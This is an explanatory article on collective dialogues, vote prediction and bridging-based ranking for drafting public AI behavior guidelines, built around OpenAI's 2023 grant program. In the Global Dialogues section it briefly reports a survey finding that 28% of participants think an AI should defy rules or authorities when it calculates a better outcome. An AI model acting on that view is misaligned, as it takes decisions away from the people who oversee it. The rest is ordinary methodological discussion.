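# Collective dialogues and bridging-based drafting of AI behavior guidelines

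## What the grant teams were asked to draft, and what counts as a usable guideline

AI behavior guidelines are written instructions for how an AI system should respond to users, such as which requests to refuse, when to give a warning, and what to do when someone asks a medical question. Staff at AI companies usually write them. Collective dialogues and bridging-based ranking are two linked methods for getting guidelines from the public instead. In a collective dialogue, many people answer open questions in writing and then vote on each other's answers. Bridging-based ranking orders those answers by how much support they get across groups that usually disagree, so an answer that both groups find acceptable ranks above one that one group loves and the other rejects. Drafters, often using a language model, then turn the top answers into guidelines.

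Several of the main trials of these methods grew out of a single grant program, which OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, ran in 2023.

### The call and the selection

OpenAI's nonprofit announced the program on May 25, 2023, in a call for proposals titled *Democratic inputs to AI*. It offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments with a democratic process for deciding what rules AI systems should follow, within the limits of the law. OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate, and reach a decision by a transparent method. Each team had to build a prototype, test it with at least 500 participants, publish a report by October 20, and release its code under an open-source license. OpenAI planned to notify the winners on July 14, so they would have about three months.

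Applicants could choose from a list of eight policy questions or write their own. One question on the list was under what conditions, if any, AI assistants should be allowed to give medical, financial or legal advice. Others concerned emotional support, the viewpoints of public figures, and whether an image generator given the prompt "a CEO" should produce varied or uniform people. OpenAI wanted questions that a yes or no could not adequately answer. It limited the program to model behavior partly because a developer can change a model to follow a recommendation and compare it with the unchanged model in an A/B test. For this to work, the recommendation must be specific enough for the developer to know what to change.

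Other parts of the call put less emphasis on producing definite text. OpenAI told applicants that advances in the process mattered more than the specific answers, and that it did not intend the results to be binding, at least for now. It listed eight factors for reviewing applications, including inclusiveness, moderation, scalability and protection against trolls. Only "actionability" concerned whether anyone could use the results, and OpenAI described it in one line without saying how to measure it.

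Some critics objected that the guidelines were not binding. *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (Moats and Ganguly, 2024), an outside review that draws on interviews with some of the teams, quotes Marci Harris of the civic-technology organization PopVox, who said such exercises are "market research" if nothing is at stake. Her objection is about legitimacy, but the lack of force plausibly affects the wording too. Courts and lawyers soon find the gaps in a vague law, but a team doesn't get that kind of correction when nobody has to apply its guidelines.

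OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. According to its January 2024 report on the results, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program*, a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose the ten winners to cover a range of backgrounds and approaches. The teams had members from 12 countries, with expertise in fields including law, journalism, peace-building and machine learning.

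### The ten projects

OpenAI lists all ten teams in the program's code repository, with short descriptions. Judging by these, three teams worked mainly on the conversation or on who takes part in it. Deliberation at Scale used small-group video calls with an AI facilitator, Making AI Transparent and Accountable used linked online and offline discussions run by the Philippine news organization Rappler, and Inclusive.AI used voting schemes for underserved groups. Four more teams aimed to produce something other than a list of guidelines. Case Law for AI Policy collected example requests and judgments on them, Democratic Fine-Tuning mapped participants' values in a "moral graph", Generative Social Choice distilled free-text opinions into a short slate with a guarantee of fair representation, and Ubuntu-AI built a platform that returns value to African artists whose work trains models.

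OpenAI describes the remaining three as designed to find proposals with strong support across polarized groups:

- Collective Dialogues for Democratic Policy Development used the dialogue platform Remesh and bridging-based ranking to draft whole policies. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, give the full text of what it produced.
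- Aligned, from the team Energize AI, had participants develop guidelines live, using an algorithm like that of Twitter's Community Notes, which publishes a note on a post only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful.
- Bridging the Recursive Public came from vTaiwan, a Taiwanese civic-participation project, and Chatham House, a policy institute in London. It combined online voting on statements with face-to-face meetings.

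Recursive Public fits OpenAI's description only loosely. According to Moats and Ganguly, the team worried that emphasizing consensus too much would hide the variety of opinion. The team used language models to group related statements by theme, and representatives of vTaiwan said they treat such statements as a starting point for in-person negotiation. Recursive Public is therefore a weaker test of drafting than the other two.

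Most of the ten teams asked participants for general principles. Moats and Ganguly attribute this partly to a popular training method that takes a list of principles as its input, and partly to OpenAI. OpenAI's call had compared AI guidelines to laws, and one team told Moats and Ganguly that the company preferred statements of what an AI should or should not do. They count Case Law as the exception. Its members argued that both people and AI systems find it very hard to know how to apply a general statement to a particular situation. Carl Miller of the Recursive Public team similarly called principles a good start for discussion but "not satisfying or efficient material for developing policy from".

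### How a written guideline reaches a model

Whether a principle is too general depends partly on how it will be used. In constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, developers write a list of principles, a language model judges answers against that list, and another model learns from those judgments. The principles can be very loose. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) cite the instruction to choose the response with "the most good qualities" and object that whoever applies it has to decide what is good. The power to set the norm then passes from the public to the model that judges the answers.

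With a rule-based reward, the developer writes precise rules about behavior, and a model grades only how well each answer follows them. Konya and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate answers on a five-point scale from breaking a rule to following it, then combined each answer's ratings into one score. A developer can use that score to build training data, block low-scoring answers while a model is in use, or check a model before release.

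Guidelines also serve as a reference for staff. One example is the Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave. OpenAI trains its models toward the document and builds evaluations from it, but *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) names humans as the document's primary audience. Employees in research, product, legal and other departments use it as a shared vocabulary when they propose changes, and outsiders can use it to tell whether a surprising answer is a bug or intended. Employees keep revising it, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an update on August 18, 2026.

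Vague wording causes a different problem in each of these uses. A grading model applies its own interpretation, perhaps quite consistently, and people may not notice. Employees settle the meaning by discussion, which is slower, but someone can at least ask them how they interpreted it. In both cases, the public approved the wording but did not decide how to interpret it.

### Objectives, rules and cases

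Suppose a user tells an assistant that their chest has felt tight since breakfast and their left arm aches, and asks whether this is just stress. Guidelines on medical advice can address that message at three levels.

An objective is an outcome or value that the AI's behavior should serve. For this message, it might be that the user gets any emergency care they need in time. The objectives that Konya and colleagues developed for mental-health questions have this form. One is that the user "avoids impulsive actions".

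A rule is an instruction about observable behavior, and a reader can check it against a single response. For example, the medical-advice policy from Collective Dialogues includes the rule that when a situation is unclear and might be an emergency, the assistant should immediately ask whether the user is in urgent, life-threatening danger. Konya and colleagues measured 67% support for this rule in their final survey of the US public.

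A case is an example request, with or without a judgment on how the AI should answer. The message about the tight chest is a case. A judgment on it could be that the AI may open by asking about an emergency, but not by writing several paragraphs on stress and muscle tension.

The levels differ in what a reader needs to know to apply them. Anyone can tell from the text of an answer whether it asked about an emergency, as the rule requires. Applying the objective means predicting whether the user will reach a hospital in time, and doing that well takes some medical knowledge. Following the rule may also fail to achieve its objective, for instance when a user who is having a heart attack replies that they feel fine. A judgment on a case needs the least interpretation, but it decides only that request. The Case Law team therefore varied each case along dimensions that experts considered relevant,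 such as where the user lives or how severe the problem is. With the chest message, one might make the user 19 years old, or have the ache begin after a session at the gym, and ask for a new judgment each time.

### Operational text and platitudes

Text is operational if independent readers can use it to agree on which responses to a given case comply. For example, several people given the emergency rule, the message about the tight chest and the two answers just described should all pass the answer that asks a question and fail the one that explains stress, even if they dislike the rule.

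A platitude is text that people who disagree about the cases can all accept, because it settles none of them. For example, a reader who thinks the assistant must ask about an emergency before anything else and a reader who thinks an adult who asked about stress should get an answer about stress can both accept that the assistant should take health questions seriously and answer responsibly. Each can also quote that sentence to defend their preferred answer.

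Not all rules are operational, and some objectives are more than platitudes. If a user says that their chest felt tight after exercise last week but has been fine since, readers could well disagree about whether this is an unclear situation that might be an emergency. The emergency rule is therefore not operational for that case, though it was for the earlier one. The objective about timely care rules out an assistant that reassures everybody. A grader cannot use it to choose between two careful answers, but a doctor can use it as a goal when writing rules.

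OpenAI sets much the same standard for its Model Spec. One of its drafting principles is that a reader should be able to take a realistic prompt and write an answer that another reader recognizes as clearly following or breaking the guidelines, with some room for judgment at the margins. By this standard, "be honest" is a good value but not a complete decision procedure. OpenAI adds that the Model Spec "should sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language". In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) concedes that its own overarching goals are too broad to dictate specific actions where they conflict. If a user wants help harming another person, for example, maximizing helpfulness conflicts with minimizing harm, and only more concrete instructions resolve the conflict.

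This standard is awkward for a process that selects text by agreement, because people agree more easily on general wording, while a model needs text specific enough to determine what it should do in particular cases. Evaluating a publicly drafted guideline therefore requires finding out whether people supported it because they agree on what the AI should do or because the wording let them avoid the question.

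Some evidence supports the first half of that tension. Konya and colleagues found 96% to 98% support among the US public for their sets of mental-health objectives, against 76% for an earlier mental-health policy that came out of the 2023 process, and they conclude that "agreeing on objectives is easier than agreeing on policies". These were separate exercises, not a controlled comparison. Konya and colleagues suspect that people who want the same outcome disagree about policies because they predict different effects, though this explanation is open to dispute. If they are right, experts can write the rules without overruling anyone. But the two readers of the chest message may predict the same effects and still disagree about how far an assistant should override the question a user actually asked. Whoever writes the rule would then be settling a dispute about values on which the public never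 agreed.

More specific wording does not always get less support. In the 2023 medical-advice policy, the most popular clause, at 81%, requires the assistant always to clarify that it is not a qualified medical professional, that it can make mistakes and that its information does not replace a consultation. Anyone can check a transcript for this. A clause that only calls for regular updates to the policy, and so decides no case, got 74%. The least popular clause, at 63%, requires the assistant to withhold diagnosis and treatment advice in general inquiries and to offer a range of research with links. The disclaimer is a small burden for nearly everyone, whereas a ban on treatment advice takes away something many users want. Support probably depends on how much a clause burdens people as well as on how general it is.

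Konya and colleagues, the Collective Dialogues team, wrote that directly implementable policies often need "tighter" language than their process produced, with clear definitions and careful handling of edge cases and loopholes. The problem had already come up in September 2023, when the grantees presented their work at OpenAI. In the transcript, OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), an OpenAI speaker lists among the open questions how to draft rules for models that are "robust to edge cases and practically useful". The Collective Dialogues presenter reported that support for the team's policy was at least 70% in every segment of the population. The team had no objective measure of the policy's quality, and the presenter asked whether anyone in the audience had one.

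## Choosing the question, recruiting participants and running the dialogue

A facilitator makes several choices before participants start writing, and some of them limit how specific the finished guideline can be. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024) places collective dialogues between surveys, which are easy to scale and count, and focus groups, where people can explain themselves. According to the paper, software is rarely the main cost, and most of the money goes on staff who consult stakeholders, recruit and inform participants, and interpret the results.

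### The question and the target public

In the process Konya and colleagues tested in 2023, facilitators begin by writing the policy issue as a question, such as "How should AI assistants handle requests for medical advice?" They also name the public whose views the policy should reflect, such as US citizens or all of humanity. This choice determines whom they recruit and which population they compare the sample with.

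The team ran the process three times with the US public, on medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccines. It chose vaccines as a stress test because Americans are politically divided over them. Each run took about two weeks, cost around $10,000 and produced roughly 5,000 written answers and nearly 100,000 votes. More than 1,500 people took part in each run, including 200 to 300 in the opening dialogue and about 1,000 in the final vote.

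A broad question makes specific text harder to write. "Medical advice" covers both a query about vitamin doses and a message about chest tightness, and a clause that has to suit both will probably be general. In their 2024 study, Konya and colleagues first interviewed mental-health experts, who recommended sorting requests by the risk to the user. The team then treated informational questions, non-urgent questions and high-risk questions as separate domains. In the high-risk domain, participants could ask for something specific, such as that the user act to make the situation less urgent, which would make little sense for a question about the history of psychiatry. The drawback of narrower domains is that incoming requests have to be sorted into them, and the team did not test how accurately a model does that.

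### The discussion guide

The discussion guide is the planned sequence of messages, polls and open prompts for the session. The 2023 guides began with demographic questions and an explanation of the session's purpose. Participants then read about AI assistants and the issue, answered prompts about their experiences and the trade-offs involved, and finally gave their own views and suggestions. The drafters worked from the answers to this last set of prompts, so earlier prompts affected the policy only by changing what people wrote later.

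The demographic questions define the segments that the facilitators later use to rank statements, so the ranking cannot account for a trait nobody asked about. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, describe how they chose which traits to ask about in a dialogue among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. They looked for traits likely to reveal relevant divisions and traits needed to check the sample, but kept the list short enough to protect anonymity.

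A typical session has about ten open prompts and lasts 15 to 60 minutes, which leaves little time for teaching. Konya and colleagues concede that their process suits only issues the public can learn about quickly, and that everyone gets the same materials regardless of what they already know. They suggest a longer process in which participants can question experts, or chatbots that adapt the explanation to each person, provided the chatbots can be kept from making things up. For the chest message, ten minutes of background is enough for a participant to say that safety should come before reassurance, but not to decide which symptoms should trigger a question about an emergency. A short lesson therefore probably leads people to give general answers.

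The team looked for signs that participants changed their minds by asking them, before and after the dialogues, whether the public has useful insights into how AI assistants should answer difficult questions. The share saying yes rose every time. This is weak evidence that participants learned about the issue, because the question measures confidence in public input. That confidence may have risen because participants had just spent a session giving their own input.

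Facilitators choose the teaching materials and prompts, and later the experts and which edits to accept. In 2023 they found the experts through their personal networks. Konya and colleagues warn that biased or ignorant facilitators could undermine the legitimacy of the process. To reduce this risk, they propose standard procedures, careful automation, a detailed facilitation guide, independent governance of the facilitators and extensive transparency.

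In the peacebuilding project, representatives of each side checked the wording of every message, question and prompt before participants saw it. For a medical guide, the reviewers could be a doctor who wants more warnings and a patient who is tired of them. They would catch slanted wording, but their opposed views might also lead them to settle on blander prompts.

### How the prompt sets the level of the answers

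A facilitator could ask about the chest message in at least three ways. Asking "What should happen to a person who sends this?" prompts participants to describe outcomes, while asking "What should an assistant do when a message might describe an emergency?" prompts them to propose rules. Showing them two possible replies and asking which is better produces judgments on a specific case.

The 2023 guides asked participants for their views and for policy suggestions. One participant wrote that if a user clearly intends to use vaccine information for a health decision, the assistant should prioritize reputable medical sources and stress the importance of consulting a professional. This statement is already worded as a rule, with a condition and two actions, though it doesn't define "reputable".

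In 2024, Konya and colleagues instead asked for good outcomes, bad outcomes and values that should limit how a chatbot pursues them, so that participants would not have to predict which chatbot behavior works best. After drafting and expert editing, one of the resulting objectives was that the user "develops a better understanding of the issue or diagnosis", which people can want without knowing what the chatbot should write.

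*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a Remesh study that used cases. About 200 people in each of five countries (Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States) judged ready-made answers to ten requests drawn from common chatbot uses, such as help with writing or travel recommendations. Participants who liked none of the answers could describe a better one, and everyone wrote their preferred answers to four more requests. The researchers wanted to learn which values people apply when they judge responses, not to draft rules. The answers people choose or write are close to what a model has to produce, but someone still has to work out the general rule behind them, because a person who prefers the shorter travel answer may like brevity or may just dislike the hotels in the longer one.

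A dialogue can also produce tests for AI behavior as well as general principles. *Democracy and AI* (2025), a year-in-review from the Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public input on AI, describes a process on political bias with about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives. The process identified truth-seeking and neutrality as shared principles and produced 400 test prompts and 107 evaluation criteria. The organization reports over 70% consensus across political groups on what counts as political bias. A developer can use the prompts and criteria to grade a particular answer, which is difficult with only a principle like neutrality.

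The choice of prompt therefore affects who writes the operational part of a guideline. If participants write only about outcomes, the drafters or the experts write any rule about when to ask about an emergency.

### One round on Remesh

Each open prompt starts a round with the same basic steps:

1. Every participant writes an answer in their own words, anonymously.
2. Remesh shows each participant some of the other answers, and the participant votes on whether they agree with each one.
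3. Remesh then shows pairs of answers, and the participant picks the one they prefer from each pair.
4. In a live session, participants see what share of the group agrees with their own answer, along with a representative selection of answers.

The agreement votes yield a percentage for each answer. Remesh also estimates how each participant would rank all the answers, and uses these rankings to choose the representative selection. It looks for a small set in which every participant has at least one answer that they prefer to nearly all the others. The selection can therefore include an answer that most people reject but a minority strongly prefers. The moderator sees more than the participants do, including common topics and the level of agreement within each segment.

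Participants see other people's views when they vote, but they never address each other directly. Konya and colleagues chose this format to reduce bias, though they list its impersonality as a limitation. The format also makes drafting harder, because someone who reads that the assistant should act on "serious symptoms" cannot ask the writer which symptoms those are.

A moderator also has to screen the answers. Goldberg and colleagues note that hateful statements discourage participation, and that near-duplicates waste people's time and leave fewer votes for each statement. Moderators need training, because a careless one could remove valid topics.

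### Live and asynchronous sessions

In a live session, everyone takes part at once, and each round lasts a few minutes. The moderator can depart from the script to follow up on a surprising answer. In an asynchronous session, people start whenever they like and vote on answers from those who came before them. They do not see how many people agree with them or the representative selection of answers. The moderator can change the questions partway through, but only people who join later see the change.

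Asynchronous sessions are easier to organize, and Konya and colleagues typically used them to collect feedback on a draft, where they did not need a live moderator. The peacebuilding project combined live and asynchronous participation. Participants began with a video call and completed the dialogue live, and the organizers then left the dialogue open for a few days for anyone who had missed the live session.

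A live moderator has a clear advantage when the aim is to produce specific text. If most people write that the assistant should take symptoms seriously, the moderator can immediately ask what it should do first. But improvised questions give the moderator more discretion, and nobody can review them in advance. Konya and colleagues recommend a strict facilitation guide to guard against bias, which would take away some of the flexibility that makes live sessions useful.

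### Predicting the missing votes

In a dialogue with 300 participants and about ten prompts, voting on everything would mean reading 299 other people's answers to each prompt, so most possible votes are missing. In the final stage of a dialogue in the 2024 study, around 300 participants wrote more than 1,000 statements, and about ten people voted on each. They cast roughly 10,000 of some 300,000 possible votes, or about 3%.

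Elicitation inference predicts the votes that participants didn't cast. *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment* (Konya, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) introduced STUMP, a model that does this by combining a language model with a latent factor model. The latent factor model represents each participant and each statement as a list of numbers learned from the votes. If a participant's numbers closely match a statement's, the model predicts that the participant will agree with it. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers, but one of them might come to reflect how cautious a participant wants the assistant to be.

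On its own, such a model has little to go on when a statement has few votes. STUMP adds information from the text. A language model first converts each statement into numbers that represent its meaning, so that similar statements start out close together. In a simplified version, the predicted probability that participant *i* agrees with statement *j* is:

σ(*u*ᵢ · *W*ᵀ*e*ⱼ)

Here *e*ⱼ is the language model's representation of the statement, and *u*ᵢ is the participant's list of numbers. The matrix *W* converts *e*ⱼ into a form that can be compared with *u*ᵢ, and the function σ turns the result into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *u* and *W* until the predictions fit the known votes. Someone who agreed that the assistant should mention an ambulance, for example, will probably be predicted to agree that it should ask about urgent danger. Konya and colleagues found that the number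 of votes needed from each participant stays constant as more participants and statements are added, which makes the method practical for large groups.

The facilitators then combine real and predicted votes to estimate agreement within each segment. For small segments, these estimates can be almost entirely predictions. Hispanic participants made up 6% of the 2024 sample, so on average they would cast fewer than one of the ten votes on a statement. Using only the real votes would not solve this, because ten votes are too few to estimate agreement precisely even for the whole group. If seven of ten people agree, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 89%.

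Revel and Pénigaud, in *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), give a reported accuracy of 75% to 80% for predictions of individual votes on Remesh. Even at that accuracy, estimates of a group's views can be far off if the mistakes fall mostly on the same statements or the same people. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues checked for such errors in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026). They tested several prediction methods, including their own version of STUMP, on 14 consultations from three platforms, hiding 15% of the votes from each method.

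One check was whether a statement's approval after prediction stayed within the 95% confidence interval around its approval in the real votes. No method met this standard for 95% of the statements in any consultation. Another check measured the largest error in any group's approval for each statement. This error averaged about 22 percentage points with the best method, a latent factor model that does not use the text. Versions of STUMP offered the best overall compromise between predicting individual votes and preserving the pattern of opinion.

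Part of the 22 points is probably noise in the test. Lequeu and colleagues had to estimate each group's true approval from the hidden votes, and two of the three consultations behind this figure have only about six votes per statement in total. They also simplified STUMP, and Remesh may have improved its model since 2022. Still, the errors are large enough to matter when a facilitator selects statements by their lowest agreement in any segment. Asking participants for more votes helps somewhat, since the group-level errors shrank as the methods received more votes per person. The 2022 paper, by contrast, had found no gain in accuracy beyond five votes per person.

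Predicted votes may be least accurate for specific statements, although none of these studies tested this. "Ask whether it is an emergency" and "ask whether it is an emergency, even if the user says it is stress" are similar in wording, so a language model will place them close together. But people might accept the first and object to the second. With few real votes on the longer statement, the model could fail to predict that objection.

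A final vote limits the damage from wrong predictions. In both the 2023 process and the peacebuilding project, participants voted directly on the finished text, without any predictions. Such a vote shows whether people reject something in the draft, but it cannot bring back an idea that was dropped at the start because of a wrong prediction.

### Who takes part

Konya and colleagues recruited through Prolific, an online service that finds paid participants for studies. In 2023 they paid $12 to $15 an hour, and about 90% of recruits finished their dialogue. For the 2024 study they balanced the sample by age, gender and political party. The table compares some of the sample's traits with the benchmarks Konya and colleagues used.

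| Trait | US benchmark | 2024 sample |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 55 or over | 37% | 35% |
| Democrat | 31% | 34% |
| Republican | 25% | 27% |
| White | 58% | 69% |
| Hispanic | 19% | 6% |
| Protestant | 46% | 31% |
| No religion | 24% | 34% |
| Household income above $150,000 | 22% | 9% |
| More excited than concerned about AI | 10% | 29% |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 52% | 19% |

Balancing worked for the traits it covered. The largest gap in the table is in opinion about AI, where the benchmark comes from a 2023 Pew Research Center survey. People who sign up for paid online studies may be more comfortable with technology than the average American of the same age and party.

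The 2023 samples had a similar skew, and the team found that participants who were more optimistic about AI were also more likely to support the policies, so the measured support was probably too high. To illustrate the correction, suppose a policy has 85% support among people who are excited about AI, 80% among those who are equally excited and concerned, and 60% among those who are concerned. Overall support would be about 78% with the 2024 sample's mix of opinions and about 70% with Pew's.

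Konya and colleagues estimated from their data that true support could be up to ten points lower than they measured. The ten-point gap was for the most skewed sample, in the final vote on medical advice, and would reduce support for that policy from 75% to about 65%. The estimate assumes that Pew's figures are exactly right, that opinions had not changed since Pew's survey, and that excitement about AI is the only trait that needs correcting, so the real error could be larger or smaller.

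Reweighting also corrects only the votes. If few people who are concerned about AI join the opening dialogue, some of the restrictions they want may never appear as statements, and no later adjustment can add them. The 2024 study used AI optimism as one of the traits that define segments, so a statement also needed support among concerned people. But if 19% of participants are concerned, a 300-person dialogue includes only about 57 of them.

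Online recruitment excludes some people. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their process works only for publics that are generally online and comfortable with technology. They suggest reaching others through on-the-ground support, voice calls and established messaging apps.

### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project has since used the same combination of Prolific and Remesh worldwide. According to its *Global Dialogues*, each session lasts 15 to 60 minutes and mixes questions repeated in every round, scenarios about how models should respond, and questions from partners such as AI companies and governments. The organization says its six dialogues in 2025 included more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries, but Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, count only about 7,500 across seven rounds.

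Many of the published findings are about attitudes. For example, the Collective Intelligence Project reports that 28% of participants think an AI system should go against rules or authorities when it calculates that this would lead to a better outcome. A developer would need to know which rules and outcomes people had in mind to turn this into a guideline. Zarinah Agnew, the organization's research director, describes using the answers for another purpose, to test "digital twins" (AI simulations of how particular demographic groups would respond).

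Hadfield and Konya measured how closely the participants match the world's population. Their index divides people into categories, such as women of a certain age in a certain country, and compares each category's share of the sample, *p*ᵢ, with its share of the population, *q*ᵢ:

GRI = 1 − ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

A score of 1 is a perfect match. Global Dialogues scores 0.34 on average by country, gender and age, which means that about 66% of the sample would have to move to other categories to match the population. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because even an ideal sample of 1,000 people can reach only about 0.79 with so many categories. The dialogues score 0.99 on gender alone, so a sample can look balanced on one trait and still match the population poorly when several traits are combined.

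Weighting the answers can correct the proportions, but it reduces precision. After weighting by country, gender and age, a round of about 1,075 people is as precise as a well-proportioned random sample of 189, which is its effective sample size. Weighting instead by country and by urban or rural residence lowers this figure to about 96, because online recruitment reaches so few rural people. The World Values Survey, a much larger international survey, scores lower on the index (0.20) because it covers fewer countries in each round, but its effective sample size is about 5,700.

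These numbers also limit what a drafter can learn from a global dialogue about disagreement between countries. Each round covers around 60 countries, with an average of about 18 participants per country, too few to estimate national support for a clause reliably. The index compares only demographic categories, and Hadfield and Konya point out that a sample can match the population on these and still be biased if the people who join differ from others in the same category, as the 2024 participants did in their optimism about AI.

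## Ranking statements by agreement across groups

After a dialogue, the facilitators have an estimate of how many people in each segment agree with each statement. They rank the statements, and the drafters work from the top of the list. In a dialogue with 1,000 statements, the drafters don't use most of them, so the choice of ranking formula has a large effect on the guideline. It may also affect how specific the guideline is, because the usual formulas count votes and don't measure whether a statement settles any question.

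### The lowest agreement in any segment

In the 2023 process, Konya and colleagues ranked statements by bridging agreement, which is the lowest agreement with a statement in any segment. If *a*ᵢⱼ is the share of segment *j* that agrees with statement *i*, and there are *N* segments, then:

*b*ᵢ = min(*a*ᵢ₁, *a*ᵢ₂, …, *a*ᵢₙ)

Suppose facilitators divide participants who have discussed messages like the one about the tight chest into three equal groups by their opinion of AI. Statement A is that the assistant should say it is not a doctor, B is that it should name the most likely cause, and C is that it should ask about other symptoms before suggesting a cause. The figures are invented.

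| Statement | Excited about AI | Equally excited and concerned | Concerned about AI | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Statement A ranks first under both formulas. The average puts B above C because B is very popular in two segments. Bridging agreement puts C above B because nearly half of the concerned segment does not agree with B. If the drafters have room for only two statements, the formula determines whether the policy directs the assistant to name a cause or to ask more questions first.

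Konya and colleagues compare the minimum to an egalitarian welfare function, which measures a society's welfare by that of its worst-off member, but with segments in place of individuals. In practice, ranking by the minimum selects statements with high overall agreement and small gaps between segments.

Using the minimum also has two weaknesses. The score depends only on the segment that agrees least, so if agreement with statement C rose from 78% to 100% among people who are excited about AI, its score would not change. The minimum also ignores how large each segment is, so a segment with 6% of the participants can block a statement as easily as one with 60%. That protects minorities, but it gives the same power to every segment the facilitators happen to list.

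### Between the average and the minimum

Because of these weaknesses, Konya and colleagues also proposed a more general formula. It is a weighted average of the segments' agreement:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ / Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ, with *w*ᵢⱼ = exp(α(*b*ᵢ − *a*ᵢⱼ)) · *s*ⱼᵝ

Here *s*ⱼ is the segment's share of the population. The parameter α controls how much extra weight goes to segments with low agreement, and β controls how much a segment's size matters. For the least agreeable segment, *b*ᵢ − *a*ᵢⱼ is zero, so the exponential factor is 1. For every other segment this factor is smaller than 1, and it shrinks as α grows. Particular values give familiar measures:

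- With α = 0 and β = 1, the formula gives overall agreement.
- With α = 0 and β = ½, large segments still count for more, but less than in proportion to their size. A segment nine times as large as another gets three times the weight.
- As α goes to infinity with β = 0, the formula approaches bridging agreement.
- With a moderate α and β = 0, it gives a "soft" minimum, in which the least agreeable segment counts most but the others still count.

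In the example, with β = 0 and α = 1, statement B scores 0.77 and statement C scores 0.75. With α = 10, B falls to 0.57 and C only to 0.74. C overtakes B when α is about 1.6.

A facilitator who picks α after seeing the votes could therefore pick the winning statement, which is a good reason to set α in advance. Konya and colleagues used the plain minimum in their experiments, but they consider the right measure an open question whose answer may depend on the situation.

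### Groups found in the votes

Polis, an open-source platform on which participants submit short statements and vote on them, sorts participants who tend to vote alike into opinion groups, so it does not need demographic questions to define them. To find these groups, it fills in each missing vote with the statement's average, reduces the table of votes to two dimensions, and runs a clustering algorithm that puts nearby participants in the same group (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, *The Structure of Bridging*, 2026).

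Polis then multiplies the groups' agreement rates. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the nonprofit behind Polis, describes the calculation. If *A*ᵢ₉ members of group *g* agree with statement *i*, out of *V*ᵢ₉ who voted on it, the score is:

Πᵍ (*A*ᵢ₉ + 1) / (*V*ᵢ₉ + 2)

The added 1 and 2 keep small numbers of votes from producing extreme estimates. A group with no votes gets an estimate of ½, and a group whose only vote is in favor gets ⅔ instead of 100%.

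According to the Computational Democracy Project, one small group that is united against a statement can keep it from scoring high. This holds when the opposition is strong: if only 10% of the concerned segment agreed with statement B, the product of the three groups' agreement rates would be about 0.09. At 55%, though, the product is 0.48 for B and 0.42 for C, so B ranks higher, as it does by the average. High agreement in the other two groups makes up for lower agreement in the concerned segment. C would rank higher only if that segment's agreement with B fell below about 48%.

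The two methods also differ when the groups are unequal in size. Blair and colleagues give an example with 100 voters, 70 in one group and 30 in the other, and a statement that 60 people approve. The minimum is highest when 60% of each group approves. The product is highest when 30 people from each group approve, which is everyone in the small group but only 43% of the large one. Polis can therefore rank a statement that most of the larger group does not approve above one that 60% of each group approves.

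Grouping people by their votes can reveal a division that the facilitators did not expect. For example, people who want a cautious assistant and people who want a direct answer might be spread across every age group and party. But the ranking then depends on how the algorithm draws the groups. Blair and colleagues tested the Polis method on data from a 2007 French presidential election survey that let voters approve several candidates. The centrist François Bayrou had the approval of 47% of voters, from across the political spectrum, but the Polis method ranked him 11th out of 12.

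Missing votes make the clustering less reliable. When Blair and colleagues hid votes in the French data, the Polis ranking became noticeably less accurate once fewer than half of the votes remained. When they hid votes in the pattern produced by Polis's own system for choosing which statements to show, the ranking at low voting rates was negatively correlated with the true one. In the public Polis datasets they examined, participants had typically cast only 15.5% of the possible votes.

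They propose dividing the participants in many ways instead of one. To score a statement, their method splits the participants by whether they approve each of the other statements in turn. For each split, it takes the lower of the two groups' approval rates for the statement being scored, then averages these minimums over all the splits. For example, suppose two of six voters approve statement *y*, and one of those two also approves statement *x*. Of the other four, three approve *x*. The rates are 50% and 75%, so *x* scores 0.5 on this split. In the French data, this method gave fairly stable rankings even with many votes missing. A second version, which rewards statements whose supporters disagree with each other on other matters, was also stable.

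These methods need statements that divide people in meaningful ways. Blair and colleagues suggest giving less weight to splits caused by platitudes and off-topic comments. That would keep a platitude from defining the divisions, but it could still rank high.

### The Community Notes model

X, formerly Twitter, uses another approach to decide which user-written notes to show under misleading posts. Contributors rate a proposed note as not helpful, somewhat helpful or helpful. The algorithm records these ratings as 0, 0.5 and 1, according to *Community Notes by X*, an explanation on the forum LessWrong. It then models each rating as a sum of four terms:

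rating ≈ μ + *i*ₚ + *i*ₙ + *f*ₚ · *f*ₙ

The first term, μ, is a baseline for all ratings. The rater intercept *i*ₚ measures how generous rater *p* is in general, and the note intercept *i*ₙ measures how well note *n* does with raters in general. The last term is the product of the rater's viewpoint and the note's slant, which is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The algorithm learns these numbers from the ratings, so X does not have to ask contributors about their politics.

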